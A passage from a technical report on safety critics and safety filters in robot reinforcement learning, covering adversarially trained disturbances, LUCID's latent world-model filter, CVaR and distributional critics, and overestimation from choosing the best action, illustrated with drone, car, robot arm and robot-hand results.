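| 5 | 0.5 m per second | 0.06% |

If a state's exact worst-case value is zero or more, the run survives whenever every disturbance stays inside D. The guarantee no longer applies once a disturbance falls outside D, though the run may still survive. The probability that every disturbance stays inside D is therefore a lower bound on the probability of survival, and calculating it requires measuring how often disturbances leave D. For a drone that could correct by 0.5 metres per second, the lower bound over 1,000 seconds is 99.94%.

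The drone in the example can correct by only 0.2 metres, so it can hold its position indefinitely only against the smallest set of disturbances in the table. The wind will almost certainly exceed that limit, but if the shifts are independent, the drone's true chance of hitting the wall in 1,000 seconds is still well under one in a million. The worst-case calculation doesn't show this because it leaves out how unlikely the wind is to keep pushing in the same direction.

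### Training a critic against an opponent

For systems too large for a grid solver, engineers train a second policy to choose the disturbances. ISAACS (Iterative Soft Adversarial Actor-Critic for Safety) trains neural networks for the controller, the disturbance policy, and a critic Q(s,a,d) that scores the state reached from s under action a and disturbance d.

1. The program first trains the controller without disturbances, and then trains a disturbance policy to attack that fixed controller.
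2. At the start of each episode, it draws a starting state and picks an opponent from a leaderboard of past disturbance policies, favouring those that have caused the most failures. The two policies then play for up to 200 steps of 0.1 seconds, and the program stores every transition.
3. It moves Q(s,a,d) towards the target (1−γ)g(s') + γ min{ g(s'), Q(s',a',d') }, where a' and d' come from the current policies.
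4. It adjusts the disturbance policy to lower Q. Less often, it adjusts the controller to raise Q.
5. At intervals, it plays the stored controllers against the stored opponents, counts the failures and drops the weakest of each.

The controller changes more slowly so that the opponent can adapt to it, which preserves the order of play in the robust update. The leaderboard keeps the controller from specialising against one opponent.

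*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) adds a task to this game. It trains separate task and safety policies, along with two disturbance policies, because the disturbance that reduces reward the most may not be the one that causes a crash. Inside the set of states where the safety policy can keep the system safe under every disturbance, the task policy is trained to maximize reward without leaving that set. Outside it, failure may be unavoidable, so the task policy copies the safety policy to limit the violation.

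Li and colleagues prove that their procedure converges to the best safety policy and the best task policy if it evaluates every policy exactly, there are finitely many states and actions, and the dynamics are deterministic given both sides' actions. Their practical algorithm replaces the exact evaluations with neural networks. *MAGICS* (2024) adjusts the updates to account for how the critic and the two policies affect one another, and proves local convergence, meaning that training reaches an equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. The proof doesn't cover training that starts farther away.

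### How a weak opponent raises the value

The critic's value is too low if the controller misses the best action, and too high if the opponent misses the worst disturbance, because the controller then does better than it would in the worst case. If the opponent in the drone example had learned to push by only 0.15 metres, the drone would always recover, and the critic would output a margin of about 0.9 metres instead of −0.1.

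Randomness in the opponent has a similar effect. The ISAACS target uses a disturbance drawn from the opponent's policy, so the critic averages over those draws. To encourage exploration, training also rewards both policies for varying their choices, though this reward shrinks over time. Until the opponent settles on the most harmful disturbance, the critic also averages over milder ones.

Hsu and colleagues measured these errors by comparing their networks with the race car's grid solution of about 91 million states. The critic's false-safe rate was 1.4%, and its false-unsafe rate was 20.4%. Against the true worst disturbance, the learned controller failed from 10.4% of the states where the solver's controller stayed safe. Simulated play against the learned opponent missed 12% of the states where the learned controller fails in the true worst case, classifying them as safe.

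Their safety filter checks each action without relying on the opponent. It simulates one step of the task policy followed by the learned controller, and computes a region around the planned path that contains every position the allowed disturbances could produce. If this region stays clear of failure for the whole look-ahead, the filter allows the action. Otherwise the robot follows the last fallback plan that passed the check. A poor controller makes the filter intervene more often but can't make an unsafe plan pass.

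They tested this from 395 starting states where the learned controller could stay safe but the task policy would fail, with the solver's adversarial disturbance acting throughout. Filtering on the sign of the critic kept 94% of runs safe. Checking each action by simulated play against the learned opponent kept 99% safe, and the region check, looking 50 steps ahead, kept all of them safe. Raising the critic's threshold to 0.05 also prevented every failure, but that threshold needed tuning by hand. The region check has a safety proof, though the proof covers only the length of the look-ahead unless each plan ends in a region already known to be safe forever. Li, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, require plans to end in such a region and demonstrate their filter on one numerical example.

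### Disturbances in a learned world model

An engineer can specify a gust in metres per second. Specifying a disturbance is harder for a robot that works from camera images through a latent world model. This network compresses each image into a list of numbers, called the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Changing one of these numbers has no clear physical meaning and may produce a state that could never occur.

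Seo and Bajcsy address this with a method called LUCID, published in October 2026. The world model predicts a probability distribution over next latent states, and the opponent replaces it with another distribution from a set F of plausible ones:

V(z) = min{ g(z), max over a of min over p in F of E_p[V(z')] }.

Here z is the latent state and E_p is the average over next states drawn from p. Training adds the usual discount. The margin g(z) comes from a classifier trained on labelled failures and lies between −1 and +1.

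A distribution must meet two conditions to belong to F. Its Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another) from the model's prediction must be below a limit. It must also put very little probability on states that a separate network scores as unlike the training data. The opponent is another network, which shifts the model's prediction and is penalized for breaking either condition.

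Seo and Bajcsy set the two limits by conformal prediction, which turns errors on held-out data into a threshold with known coverage. For each held-out trajectory, the program finds the largest divergence between the model's prediction and the encoder's output for the images that followed. The limit is a high quantile of these divergences. For the simulated car, with 1,000 held-out trajectories and a target of 99%, it is the 991st smallest. A new trajectory from the same source stays within the limit at every step with probability at least 99%.

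V is still an average, because the opponent picks a distribution and not an outcome. Suppose the model gives a 1% chance of a crash, with margin −1, and a 99% chance of a margin of +1. With a divergence limit of 1, the opponent can raise the chance of a crash to about 36%. The average is then 0.28, so a filter with its threshold at zero allows the action. The opponent would need a limit of 4.6, the natural logarithm of 100, to make the crash certain. If the classifier's outputs are close to ±1, a positive value means only that the chance of surviving until the random stop is above one half, as it did for the hovering drone, but here under the least favourable dynamics in F.

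### What LUCID achieved

Seo and Bajcsy first ran tests on the simulated car, where they could compute the true worst-case value. In one version, a disturbance of up to 0.3 m/s along each axis pushed the car off course. They compared LUCID with three critics trained on the same world model. The nominal critic averages over predicted next states, the worst-of-ten critic draws ten next states and keeps the lowest value, and the CVaR critic averages the worst 5% of its predicted outcomes. For the last column, they filtered 1,000 random action sequences, half of which would have failed under the worst disturbance.

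| Critic | Unsafe states it passed | Safe states it rejected | Runs that failed with the filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal | 33.7% | 0.0% | 21.8% |
| Worst of ten | 1.7% | 16.2% | 3.4% |
| CVaR, worst 5% | 8.7% | 2.8% | 8.4% |
| LUCID | 6.6% | 2.3% | 2.1% |

Seo and Bajcsy argue that critics relying on a few samples miss rare, harmful outcomes. This fits the CVaR result, but the worst-of-ten critic accepted fewer unsafe states than LUCID did and erred mainly by rejecting safe ones. This may be because the world model fits a Gaussian to a disturbance with a hard limit, so some of the ten draws are worse than any disturbance that can occur.

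The critic's accuracy depended heavily on the size of F. Halving the divergence limit made the critic accept 27.1% of unsafe states as safe. Doubling the limit made it reject 73.3% of safe states, and removing the familiarity condition made it reject 75.9% of them.

The next experiment used a simulated robot arm that had to tilt one block so that another slid off it onto a third. The sliding block's mass, friction and bounciness varied between runs, and the robot could not observe them. The table gives results for two task policies, with 2,000 runs each. Runs that neither succeeded nor failed ran out of time.

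| Filter | Policy 1 (DreamerV3): success / failure | Policy 2 (Diffusion Policy): success / failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% / 54% | 55% / 42% |
| Nominal | 45% / 54% | 56% / 40% |
| CVaR, worst 10% | 39% / 48% | 13% / 19% |
| LUCID without the familiarity condition | 0% / 43% | 0% / 11% |
| LUCID | 73% / 19% | 63% / 24% |

LUCID also helped when the researchers fixed the block's physical properties. The DreamerV3 policy's failure rate fell from 56% without a filter to 39% with the nominal filter and 18% with LUCID. There was no physical disturbance, so the opponent must have compensated for what the cameras could not show and for errors in the world model.

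However, the opponent can only choose among outcomes that the world model can represent. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a car with two forbidden regions, one of which it never entered in the training data. When the car drove into that region, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place. To prevent such errors, the paper trains several predictors and counts a transition as a failure if their predictions disagree by more than a calibrated amount. LUCID's robot-arm experiment includes a penalty of this kind in the margin.

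The hardware test used a robot arm to serve a fried egg from a spatula onto a plate without dropping it or flipping it over. The researchers varied the friction by leaving the spatula bare or covering it with one of two kinds of tape. They replayed 50 recorded trajectories on each surface, of which 20 had originally succeeded and 30 had failed. LUCID reduced the failure rate from 44% to 13%. Seo and Bajcsy do not name the baseline for this result, but it is more likely to be the nominal filter than the robot with no filter, because 60% of the recordings had originally failed. If both rates come from these 150 replays per filter, there were about 66 failures with the baseline and 20 with LUCID, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

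### What the calibration guarantees

The conformal guarantee is about coverage, meaning how often F contains the transitions that occur, averaged over trajectories like those in the calibration data. It doesn't hold separately for each kind of situation. If one household in a hundred has a very oily spatula, F could exclude all transitions with very oily spatulas and still meet a 99% target.

The amount of calibration data also limits the guarantee. The hardware test used 50 held-out trajectories, so the guaranteed coverage can be at most 50/51, or about 98%. Even at that level, one calibration set in 20 would give a true coverage below about 94%.

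Using the filter weakens the guarantee further, because the opponent steers the model's predictions away from the calibration data and the filter changes where the robot goes. Seo and Bajcsy acknowledge the first problem. They also point out that the penalties do not strictly keep the opponent inside F, and that training may not find the most harmful distribution in it. Their proof that the robust value never exceeds the true value under any dynamics in F applies only to an exact solution of the game. The trained critic may still overestimate the value, as the race car's critic did because its opponent was weak.

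### The charge of excess caution

Some of LUCID's results support the objection that worst-case methods are too cautious. LUCID replayed 100 successful human-operated recordings of the block task under 20 physical settings each. The filter cut failures from 47% to 11%, but the success rate barely changed, from 33% to 34%. More than half of the filtered replays neither failed nor completed the task.

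Defenders can reply that much of this caution comes from how the critic was trained or which disturbance set was chosen. The race car's critic wrongly rejected states at a rate of 20.4%, but Hsu and colleagues measured that rate against the exact worst-case solution, so it reflects errors in the networks. In *Learning Predictive Safety Filter via Decomposition of Robust Invariant Set*, Li and colleagues judge how conservative a filter is by the size of its safe set. By that measure, an exact worst-case value is as permissive as possible, because it accepts every state from which some policy can stay safe against every disturbance in D. Guarding against the worst case also doesn't always hurt a robot's performance, since LUCID raised the DreamerV3 policy's success rate from 44% to 73%.

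This defence depends on whether D is reasonable. Wind records or a calibration set can justify a limit, although a limit taken from data is also a claim about probability. No choice of D deals well with a failure that is rare, sudden and impossible to correct. If D includes the hovering drone's motor failure, every state is unsafe, and if D leaves it out, the failure has no effect on the value.

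## Learning the bad tail of the margin

A tail measure is a compromise between the worst-case value and the average margin. It scores a state by the worst few per cent of its runs, and the engineer chooses the percentage.

### Quantiles and CVaR

The α-quantile of the minimum margin M is the smallest number m such that M ≤ m in at least a fraction α of runs. CVaR at level α is the mean of M over the worst fraction α of runs. In the three-action example, the worst 5% of A's runs all have M = −1, and the worst 5% of B's all have M = 0.02. The worst 5% of C's runs are the 1% with M = −10 and another 4% with M = 0.05, so C's CVaR is (0.01 × (−10) + 0.04 × 0.05) / 0.05 = −1.96.

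| Action | 5% quantile | CVaR at 1% | CVaR at 5% | CVaR at 10% | Average (CVaR at 100%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.05 | −10 | −1.96 | −0.96 | −0.05 |

At α = 1%, CVaR equals the worst case for all three actions, and at 100% it equals the average. B ranks first at every level up to 99%, but A and C swap places at about 9.6%, so which of those two ranks higher depends on α.

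The quantile ranks C first because it doesn't depend on outcomes beyond the 5% mark. If C's rare failure were 1,000 metres deep, its 5% quantile would still be 0.05, while its CVaR would fall to about −200. Chapman, Fauß and Smith (2021), in *On Optimizing the Conditional Value-at-Risk of a Maximum Cost*, prefer CVaR for this reason. In their stormwater example, pipes built for the worst possible flow may cost too much, but designers can build for the average peak water level in the worst few per cent of cases.

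Requiring the margin's α-quantile to be non-negative is a way of writing a chance constraint. If the 5% quantile is zero or more, at most 5% of runs fail, and if fewer than 5% of runs fail, the quantile is zero or more.

Requiring a non-negative CVaR is stricter. If 5% or more of the runs failed, the worst 5% would all be failures and their mean would be negative, so a CVaR of zero or more at 5% implies a failure probability below 5%. How far below depends on the depth of the failures. Suppose a fraction p of runs fail, at an average depth d. The other runs in the tail have a minimum margin of at most g(s), so for CVaR to be non-negative,

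p ≤ α g(s) / (g(s) + d).

For the hovering drone, with margins of +1 and −1, this allows a failure probability of up to 2.5% at α = 5%. If the failed margin were −9, the limit would be 0.5%. Action C's safe runs have a margin of only 5 centimetres, so C would have to fail less than once in 4,000 runs.

If every acceptable state has a margin of zero, as in the stormwater tanks, any possible failure makes CVaR negative. Chapman and colleagues therefore define their risk-sensitive safe sets with a tolerance r as well as a level α. A state is in the set if some policy can keep the CVaR of the deepest violation at or below r. Lowering r or α shrinks the set.

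CVaR also resembles the worst-case value in that both have an implicit opponent. CVaR is the lowest average an opponent could produce by changing the probabilities of the runs, if no probability may grow by more than a factor of 1/α. At α = 5% that factor is 20, so the opponent raises C's crash probability from 1% to 20%, and the average becomes 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0.05 = −1.96, as before.

### A recursion for the whole distribution

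To compute a quantile or a CVaR, a critic needs the distribution of the outcome and not just its mean. Let Z(s) be a random number standing for the outcome of a run from s under a fixed policy. The distributional form of the safety equation is

Z(s) has the same distribution as (1−γ)g(s) + γ min{ g(s), Z(s') }.

A program samples Z(s) by drawing a next state s', drawing an outcome from Z(s'), and applying the minimum to that outcome. A critic that learns such a distribution is called a distributional critic.

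The undiscounted calculation works backwards in time for the robot that passes a pillar with 0.2 metres to spare, crosses open floor with 1 metre to spare and then meets a wet patch.

- After the wet patch, Z is +1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.
- On the open floor, where the margin is 1, Z has the same two values with the same probabilities.
- At the pillar, the minimum caps the good outcome at 0.2. Z is 0.2 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4.

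The mean at the pillar is −0.28, which is the true expected minimum margin, whereas the ordinary critic gave 0.2. This critic applies the minimum to each outcome separately, before any averaging, so Jensen's inequality introduces no bias. The critic also doesn't need the running minimum as an extra input, provided the policy is fixed.

The solution is unique for γ below 1, because the contraction argument for the ordinary update also holds for each pair of sampled outcomes.

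The distributional critic removes the error due to the wet patch but not the error due to the discount. At γ = 0.9, Z at the pillar is 0.2 in the good runs and −0.70 in the bad ones, with a mean of −0.16. The expected minimum margin under random stopping is −0.19, and the ordinary critic's value is 0.20.

The discount therefore changes what the sign of a quantile means. Suppose the drone's motor fails at step τ. The discounted value of that run is 1 − 2γ^τ. At γ = 0.99, this is negative only if τ is 68 or less, so a non-negative 5% quantile means that at most 5% of runs fail within 68 steps. Later failures don't affect the sign. With a failed margin of −10 instead of −1, the cut-off rises to 238 steps. An engineer who reads the quantile as a chance constraint has to work out this horizon, which depends on both γ and the size of the margins.

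### Outputs, losses and reading the tail

A common design fixes a set of quantile levels, such as 0.5%, 1.5% and so on up to 99.5%, and gives the network one output for each. For a recorded transition, the program applies the update to each quantile value at the next state to get a target, then compares every output with every target.

For the output at level τ, the loss is τ times the distance to a target above the output, or 1−τ times the distance to a target below it. At the 5% level, the loss penalizes an output that is too high 19 times as much as one that is too low by the same amount, so training moves the output toward the point where 5% of the targets lie below it. The program computes CVaR at 5% by averaging the lowest five of 100 such outputs.

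A critic with too few outputs can miss a rare failure. Action C crashes in 1% of runs. With 100 outputs, the lowest is −10 and the next four are 0.05, and these five average to the correct −1.96. With only 20 outputs, the lowest is at the 2.5% level, which is above the 1% crash rate, so every output is 0.05 and even a perfectly trained critic misses the failure.

The other common design fixes a set of values, such as 101 evenly spaced from −10 to 10, and learns the probability of each. An updated target usually falls between two of these values, so the program splits its probability between them, giving more to the nearer one. The loss is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the predicted probabilities match the targets. To compute CVaR, the program starts from the lowest value, adds up probability until it reaches α, and averages the values covered, weighted by their probabilities.

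These bins are 0.2 apart, so action B's certain margin of 0.02 becomes a 90% chance of 0 and a 10% chance of 0.2. Its CVaR at 5% is then 0 instead of 0.02. The error is small in metres, but it can matter for a filter with its threshold near zero.

### One tail for the run, or a new tail at every step

CVaR can apply to a whole run or to parts of it, and the results differ. Chapman and colleagues contrast their measure with a framework that limits the CVaR of the violation at each time separately. Suppose a machine has a margin of −1 in 1% of steps and +1 in the rest, independently at each step. The 5% CVaR of the margin at any single step is 0.6, which looks safe. But over 100 steps, 63% of runs contain at least one failure, so the 5% CVaR of the minimum margin is −1.

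Another approach replaces the average in the Bellman equation with CVaR, so that each state's value depends on the worst α fraction of next values. This nested version has an ordinary recursion, but it does not give the CVaR of the run and can overestimate or underestimate it.

- *Repeated bad luck.* A drone starts 2.5 metres from a wall and, in each of three seconds, has a 5% chance of a gust that moves it 1 metre closer. Nested CVaR at 5% assumes a gust every second and gives −0.5 metres, although three gusts occur in only one run in 8,000. The whole run's CVaR is 1.35 metres.
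- *A single sudden failure.* The hovering drone has a 1% chance of motor failure at each of five steps. Nested CVaR at 5% raises this to 20% per step and gives −0.34. About 4.9% of runs fail, so the worst 5% are nearly all failures, and the whole run's CVaR is −0.96.

Chapman, Fauß and Smith make the more general complaint that nested measures are hard to interpret.

Applying CVaR to the whole run causes a difficulty when the critic also has to choose actions. Suppose a delivery robot starts with a margin of 2 metres and keeps at least that margin throughout 95% of runs. In the other 5%, it reaches a junction with two lanes. The narrow lane always leaves a margin of 0.1 metres. The wide lane leaves 1 metre nine times in ten, but one time in ten the robot ends up 1 metre inside a wall.

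At the start, the worst 5% of runs are exactly those that reach the junction. Over those runs, the wide lane gives an average of 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.8 and the narrow lane gives 0.1, so the best plan is to take the wide lane. But once the robot is at the junction, the worst 5% of runs from there all crash if it takes the wide lane. CVaR is now −1 for the wide lane and 0.1 for the narrow one, so the narrow lane is now the better choice.

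Control theorists call this time inconsistency. Measured from the start, the wide lane adds only a 0.5% chance of a crash, but at the junction the chance is 10%. An operator might reasonably prefer either choice. But a critic that picks the action with the best CVaR afresh in every state will take the narrow lane, so its CVaR at the start will be 0.1, even though another policy achieves 0.8.

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Chapman et al.) describes two ways researchers handle the fact that a plan with the best CVaR at the start may not have the best CVaR later. One treats the problem as a game between the controller and its own future decisions. The other commits to the plan chosen at the start, which is guaranteed to be best only when judged from the start, though in some studies it also performed well later.

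A safety filter that recomputes CVaR at each step has the same weakness as the filter with the 99% threshold, because the small risks it allows can add up to more than α over a long run.

### Restoring the recursion

Committing to the starting plan requires some memory of what the plan was. CVaR can be written as

CVaR of M = max over c of { c − (1/α) E[(c − M)⁺] },

where c is a target level for the margin and (c − M)⁺ is the shortfall below it. The best c is the α-quantile. For action C at 5%, c = 0.05 gives 0.05 − 20 × 0.01 × 10.05 = −1.96.

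The formula splits the problem into two parts. For a fixed c, the controller has to minimise an ordinary average, the expected shortfall at the end of the run. That shortfall depends only on the final minimum margin, so the state needs one extra number, the running minimum z, and the usual backward recursion then works on pairs (s, z):

1. At the end of the run, the cost is (c − z)⁺.
2. At each earlier step, the controller picks the action with the lowest average cost over next states, with z updated to the lower of z and the new margin.
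3. The program repeats this for many values of c and keeps the one with the highest c − cost/α.

At the junction, the narrow lane is better with c = 0.1, because it has no shortfall and the wide lane sometimes does. With c = 1, the wide lane is better, because it falls 2 short one time in ten, while the narrow lane always falls 0.9 short. The best result is 0.1 for c = 0.1 and 0.8 for c = 1, so the outer search chooses c = 1. The robot keeps this c until it reaches the junction, so it still chooses the wide lane there.

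In the paper with Fauß and Smith, Chapman and colleagues prove that this procedure gives the exact optimum over a finite horizon, and that an optimal policy exists, if the costs are bounded, the dynamics and costs are continuous, and the set of controls is compact. They demonstrate it on a two-dimensional stormwater system. They acknowledge that the extra variable and the reliance on dynamic programming limit the size of system the method can handle. Every new value of c also requires solving the whole problem again.

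### A cheaper bound, and exponential risk

*Risk-sensitive safety analysis using Conditional Value-at-Risk* avoids the extra variable by settling for a bound. With this report's sign convention, it is

CVaR of M ≥ −(1/κ) log( (1/α) E[ Σ over t of e^(−κ g(s_t)) ] ),

where κ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. Three facts lie behind it. The largest of several positive numbers is at most their sum, so the sum of the exponentials can stand in for the worst moment. The CVaR of a non-negative cost is at most its average divided by α. And because the logarithm is concave, Jensen's inequality lets it move outside the CVaR at the price of a looser bound.

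The expectation is now of a sum, so ordinary dynamic programming can compute it on the original state. Because α appears only in a final division, the same solution works for every α.

But the bound can be very loose, and no single κ suits every case. The table gives the bound on CVaR at 5% for the three actions.

| Action | True CVaR at 5% | Bound, κ = 1 | Bound, κ = 10 | Bound, κ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
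| A | −1 | −3.89 | −1.29 | −1.03 |
| B | 0.02 | −2.98 | −0.28 | −0.01 |
| C | −1.96 | −8.39 | −9.84 | −9.98 |

Raising κ makes the bound nearly exact for A and B. For C, it pushes the bound towards the worst case, because the exponential of a deep failure outweighs all other outcomes, however rare the failure is. The bound also loosens over long runs. If the margin stays constant for 100 time steps, the bound at 5% with κ = 10 is 0.76 metres too low.

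Without the division by α, and with M itself in place of the sum, this becomes the older exponential risk measure, −(1/κ) log E[e^(−κM)]. For small κ it is roughly the mean minus κ/2 times the variance, and for large κ it approaches the worst case. When costs add up over time, it has a Bellman equation on the original state, so it avoids time inconsistency. Its weaknesses are in how to interpret it:

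- Variance counts good surprises as well as bad ones. Action A has a variance of 10.9 and C has a variance of 1.0, mostly because A occasionally ends with 10 metres to spare.
- κ has units. An engineer who changes the margin from metres to centimetres must divide κ by 100 to keep the same ranking, whereas α stays the same.
- If κ is too large, the criterion can break down altogether in linear systems with Gaussian noise.

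Chapman, Fauß and Smith add that κ is hard to interpret precisely, which makes it awkward to use in a system that must meet a stated requirement.

### Errors in a thin tail

A smaller α leaves less data to learn from. Out of 1,000 runs, 50 determine CVaR at 5% and only 10 determine it at 1%. Suppose the margin is +1 in safe runs and −1 in failed ones, and 0.5% of runs fail. With 1,000 runs, the average margin of 0.99 has a standard error of about 0.005. CVaR at 5% is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.09, and CVaR at 1% is 0 with a standard error of 0.45. The standard error grows because calculating CVaR here divides any error in the estimated failure probability by α.

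CVaR also divides the network's errors by α. A network that spreads probability over bins rarely gives any bin exactly zero. If it leaves 0.1% on the bin at −10, action B's average falls by only 0.01, but its CVaR drops from 0.02 to −0.18 at α = 5% and to −0.98 at α = 1%, which makes a safe action look dangerous.

Missing data has the opposite effect. If the training set contains 100 samples of action C, there is a 37% chance that none of them is a crash. In that case, the critic learns a CVaR of 0.05 at every level, and a larger network or a better loss cannot correct the error because the data contain no crashes.

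### The distributional reachability certificate

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with an Uncertainty-Aware Reachability Certificate*, used the distributional recursion to reduce the number of failures a robot has while it learns. Their program trains five neural networks to predict the next state, each giving a Gaussian distribution, and generates short imagined runs from them. At every step it picks one of the five at random. The safety critic learns from these runs and outputs only a mean and a standard deviation, as if Z were Gaussian. A low quantile is then the mean minus k standard deviations, where k = 2 corresponds to 2.3% and k = 1 to 16%. (The paper reverses the signs, so positive means a violation.)

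The method trains two policies. The main policy is trained to earn reward while keeping the low quantile above zero, and the shield policy is trained only to raise that quantile. During training, the shield's action replaces any main action that the critic rates as unsafe. In tests, the program instead tries mixtures of the two actions and uses the one closest to the main action that the critic rates as safe, which loses less reward.

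In one of the four tasks, a cart earned reward for moving off centre but had to stay within limits and keep a pole upright. In another, a quadrotor tracked a circle that extended outside its permitted height range. The other two were navigation tasks with hazards. Over five seeds, the method had fewer violations during training than each of the seven comparison algorithms on every task. Its reward was similar to theirs, though sometimes slightly lower.

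To test the quantile, Yu and colleagues switched off the shield on one navigation task and varied k from −1 to 3. Violations during training fell as k rose, while the reward hardly changed. They attribute the stable reward to the five networks agreeing more as they see more data, which shrinks the standard deviation and makes k matter less. The experiment is good evidence that a cautious quantile reduces failures, but it doesn't show that k = 2 gives a 2.3% failure rate.

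The Gaussian assumption can make failure probabilities badly wrong even when the mean and standard deviation are exactly right. It gives 49% for action A and 52% for action C, when the true figures are 90% and 1%. It can also let a dangerous state pass the test at k = 2. If a robot keeps 1 metre of room in 81 runs out of 100 and ends 1 centimetre inside a wall in the other 19, the mean is still more than two standard deviations above zero. Without the Gaussian assumption, passing the test guarantees only that no more than one run in five fails. Yu and colleagues accept that a Gaussian may be a coarse fit and point to more flexible critics.

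Yu and colleagues' distribution also mixes two kinds of uncertainty. The wet floor causes noise that remains however much data the robot collects, while disagreement between the five networks reflects ignorance, which more data can reduce. They describe the variance as representing the ignorance, but it includes both because each network also predicts noise.

The distinction matters because choosing a network at random at every step treats uncertainty about which network is right as randomness in the dynamics. Suppose one of the five networks predicts that the robot slips at every step, the other four predict that it never does, and three slips in a row cause a crash. If the networks are equally likely to be right, the chance of a crash is 20%. Choosing a network at random at each step produces three slips in a row only 0.8% of the time, so the 5% quantile looks safe. Keeping the same network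 throughout each imagined run would not fully solve this, because the critic learns from single transitions and would still blend the five predictions wherever their runs pass through the same state.

### A CVaR critic for a robot hand

A more recent test, in *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (Chuang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), used a critic with fixed bins. The paper trains a robot hand with 16 joints to move an object through a long series of target positions without dropping it. The safety margin is 0.3 metres minus the distance between the object and the base of the hand. Every target lies within about 0.2 metres of the base, so a negative margin means the object has fallen.

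One of Chuang and colleagues' safety filters uses the discounted safety equation at γ = 0.997. It has two critics, each of which spreads probability over 101 bins from −1 to 1. If the margin is in metres, the bins are 2 centimetres apart. The filter computes the CVaR from each critic and uses the lower value. Chuang and colleagues tried two rules for choosing the action. The switching rule replaces the task action with the fallback action when the CVaR is 0.001 or below. The gradual rule tries 16 actions between the task action and the fallback action. It subtracts 0.001 from every CVaR, including the fallback's, and takes the action closest to the task action whose result is at least β times the fallback's.

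The comparison also includes ResSafe, a filter that doesn't predict danger explicitly. It uses a second policy that adds a correction to every task action. Training rewards this policy for each step without a drop and reduces the reward for larger corrections. The table gives results for a simulated rubber duck, with 1,024 parallel runs of 50 targets each.

| Filter | α | β | Targets reached | Targets with a drop | Average time to first drop |
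|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 92.1% | 9.1% | 154 s |
| ResSafe | – | – | 91.3% | 4.5% | 266 s |
| CVaR, switching | 0.5 | – | 90.8% | 9.4% | 147 s |
| CVaR, switching | 0.1 | – | 79.3% | 8.2% | 154 s |
| CVaR, switching | 0.05 | – | 60.6% | 5.7% | 195 s |
| CVaR, gradual | 0.3 | 0.9 | 87.4% | 6.6% | 185 s |
| CVaR, gradual | 0.3 | 0.95 | 82.0% | 4.8% | 230 s |
| CVaR, gradual | 0.1 | 0.99 | 9.6% | 0.5% | 445 s |

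Lowering α made the filter more cautious. With the switching rule, going from 0.5 to 0.1 reduced the share of targets reached by 11.5 percentage points but the drop rate by only 1.2 points. The gradual rule had a better trade-off, but at a drop rate close to ResSafe's, its share of targets reached was still 9 points lower than ResSafe's.

Chuang and colleagues suggest that drops are hard to foresee, because an object in a grasp that seems stable can slip after a barely visible finger movement. A filter that corrects every action slightly doesn't have to predict which one will cause the slip. The comparison also favoured ResSafe because its critic received exact simulator data during training, such as contact forces and friction. The CVaR critic received only what the robot can sense, because the filter needs that critic at run time.

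The fallback policy may be another reason. Chuang and colleagues trained it to maximise the mean of the critic's distribution, although the filter evaluates actions by the tail. With the three actions, such a fallback chooses A, so a filter that uses CVaR at 5% would replace C with A, the same harmful swap that a filter using the mean makes. Training the fallback to maximise the same CVaR would prevent this, at least in a single decision, because B has the highest CVaR of the three.

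The experiment can't separate these explanations, and Chuang and colleagues did not compare the critic's CVaR with the worst outcomes that occurred. They tested the CVaR filters only in simulation and only on the duck. On the real hand, where the task policy used motion capture to locate the object, ResSafe cut drops from 16 to 4 over 1,200 targets.

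## Correcting the optimism that comes from picking the best action

Using a safety critic to choose actions tends to make its values too high, whichever measure of safety it learns. The Q-learning target takes a maximum over next actions, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually high partly because of error. A critic that only evaluates a fixed policy, such as the probability critic in the drone race, avoids this problem because its target has no maximum over actions.

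Suppose a robot has ten actions, each with a true value of −0.1, so it can't avoid failure. The critic's estimates are right on average, but each has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The largest of ten such errors averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the highest estimate averages −0.1 + 0.154 = +0.054. The highest estimate is above zero 82% of the time, and the critic then wrongly classifies the state as safe. Even with four actions, the highest estimate averages slightly above zero.

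Picking the highest estimate can overstate an action's value even when the errors are neither random nor independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) consider m actions that share one true value, with estimates whose errors average to zero across the actions and have a mean square of C. They prove that the highest estimate is at least √(C/(m−1)) too high. With ten actions and C = 0.01, that is at least 0.033. They also fitted a polynomial for each of ten actions to exact, noise-free values at a few points, and the highest polynomial was above the truth almost everywhere. A more flexible polynomial passed through every sampled point but had larger errors between them, which made the overestimate worse, so a larger network won't reliably fix the problem.

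A reward critic can tolerate some of this optimism, because overestimating every action's value by the same amount changes neither the ranking of actions nor the policy. *Don't Trade Off Safety* (2025), a paper on learning from recorded data, points out that a critic of safety costs lacks this protection, because underestimating the cost can make the policy unsafe. A safety filter lacks it too, because it compares the value with a fixed threshold.

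### What the cap removes

The safety target is the lower of the present margin g(s) and the highest next value, which caps the error only in some states. The table uses ten actions with the same errors as before and leaves out the discount.

| Situation | Margin now | True value of every next action | Correct target | Average target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving away from the closest obstacle | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
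| Already in failure | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.10 |
| Touching the wall, about to go through | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.005 |
| Approaching the wall too fast | 2 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.054 |

In the first two rows, the present margin is the lowest of the run, so the cap removes the upward error completely. In the last row, the margin is 2 metres, and the cap would only limit upward errors larger than 2.1 metres. The braking robot at 9 metres and 5 m/s has an exact value of −1, so the cap would allow an upward error of up to 10 metres.

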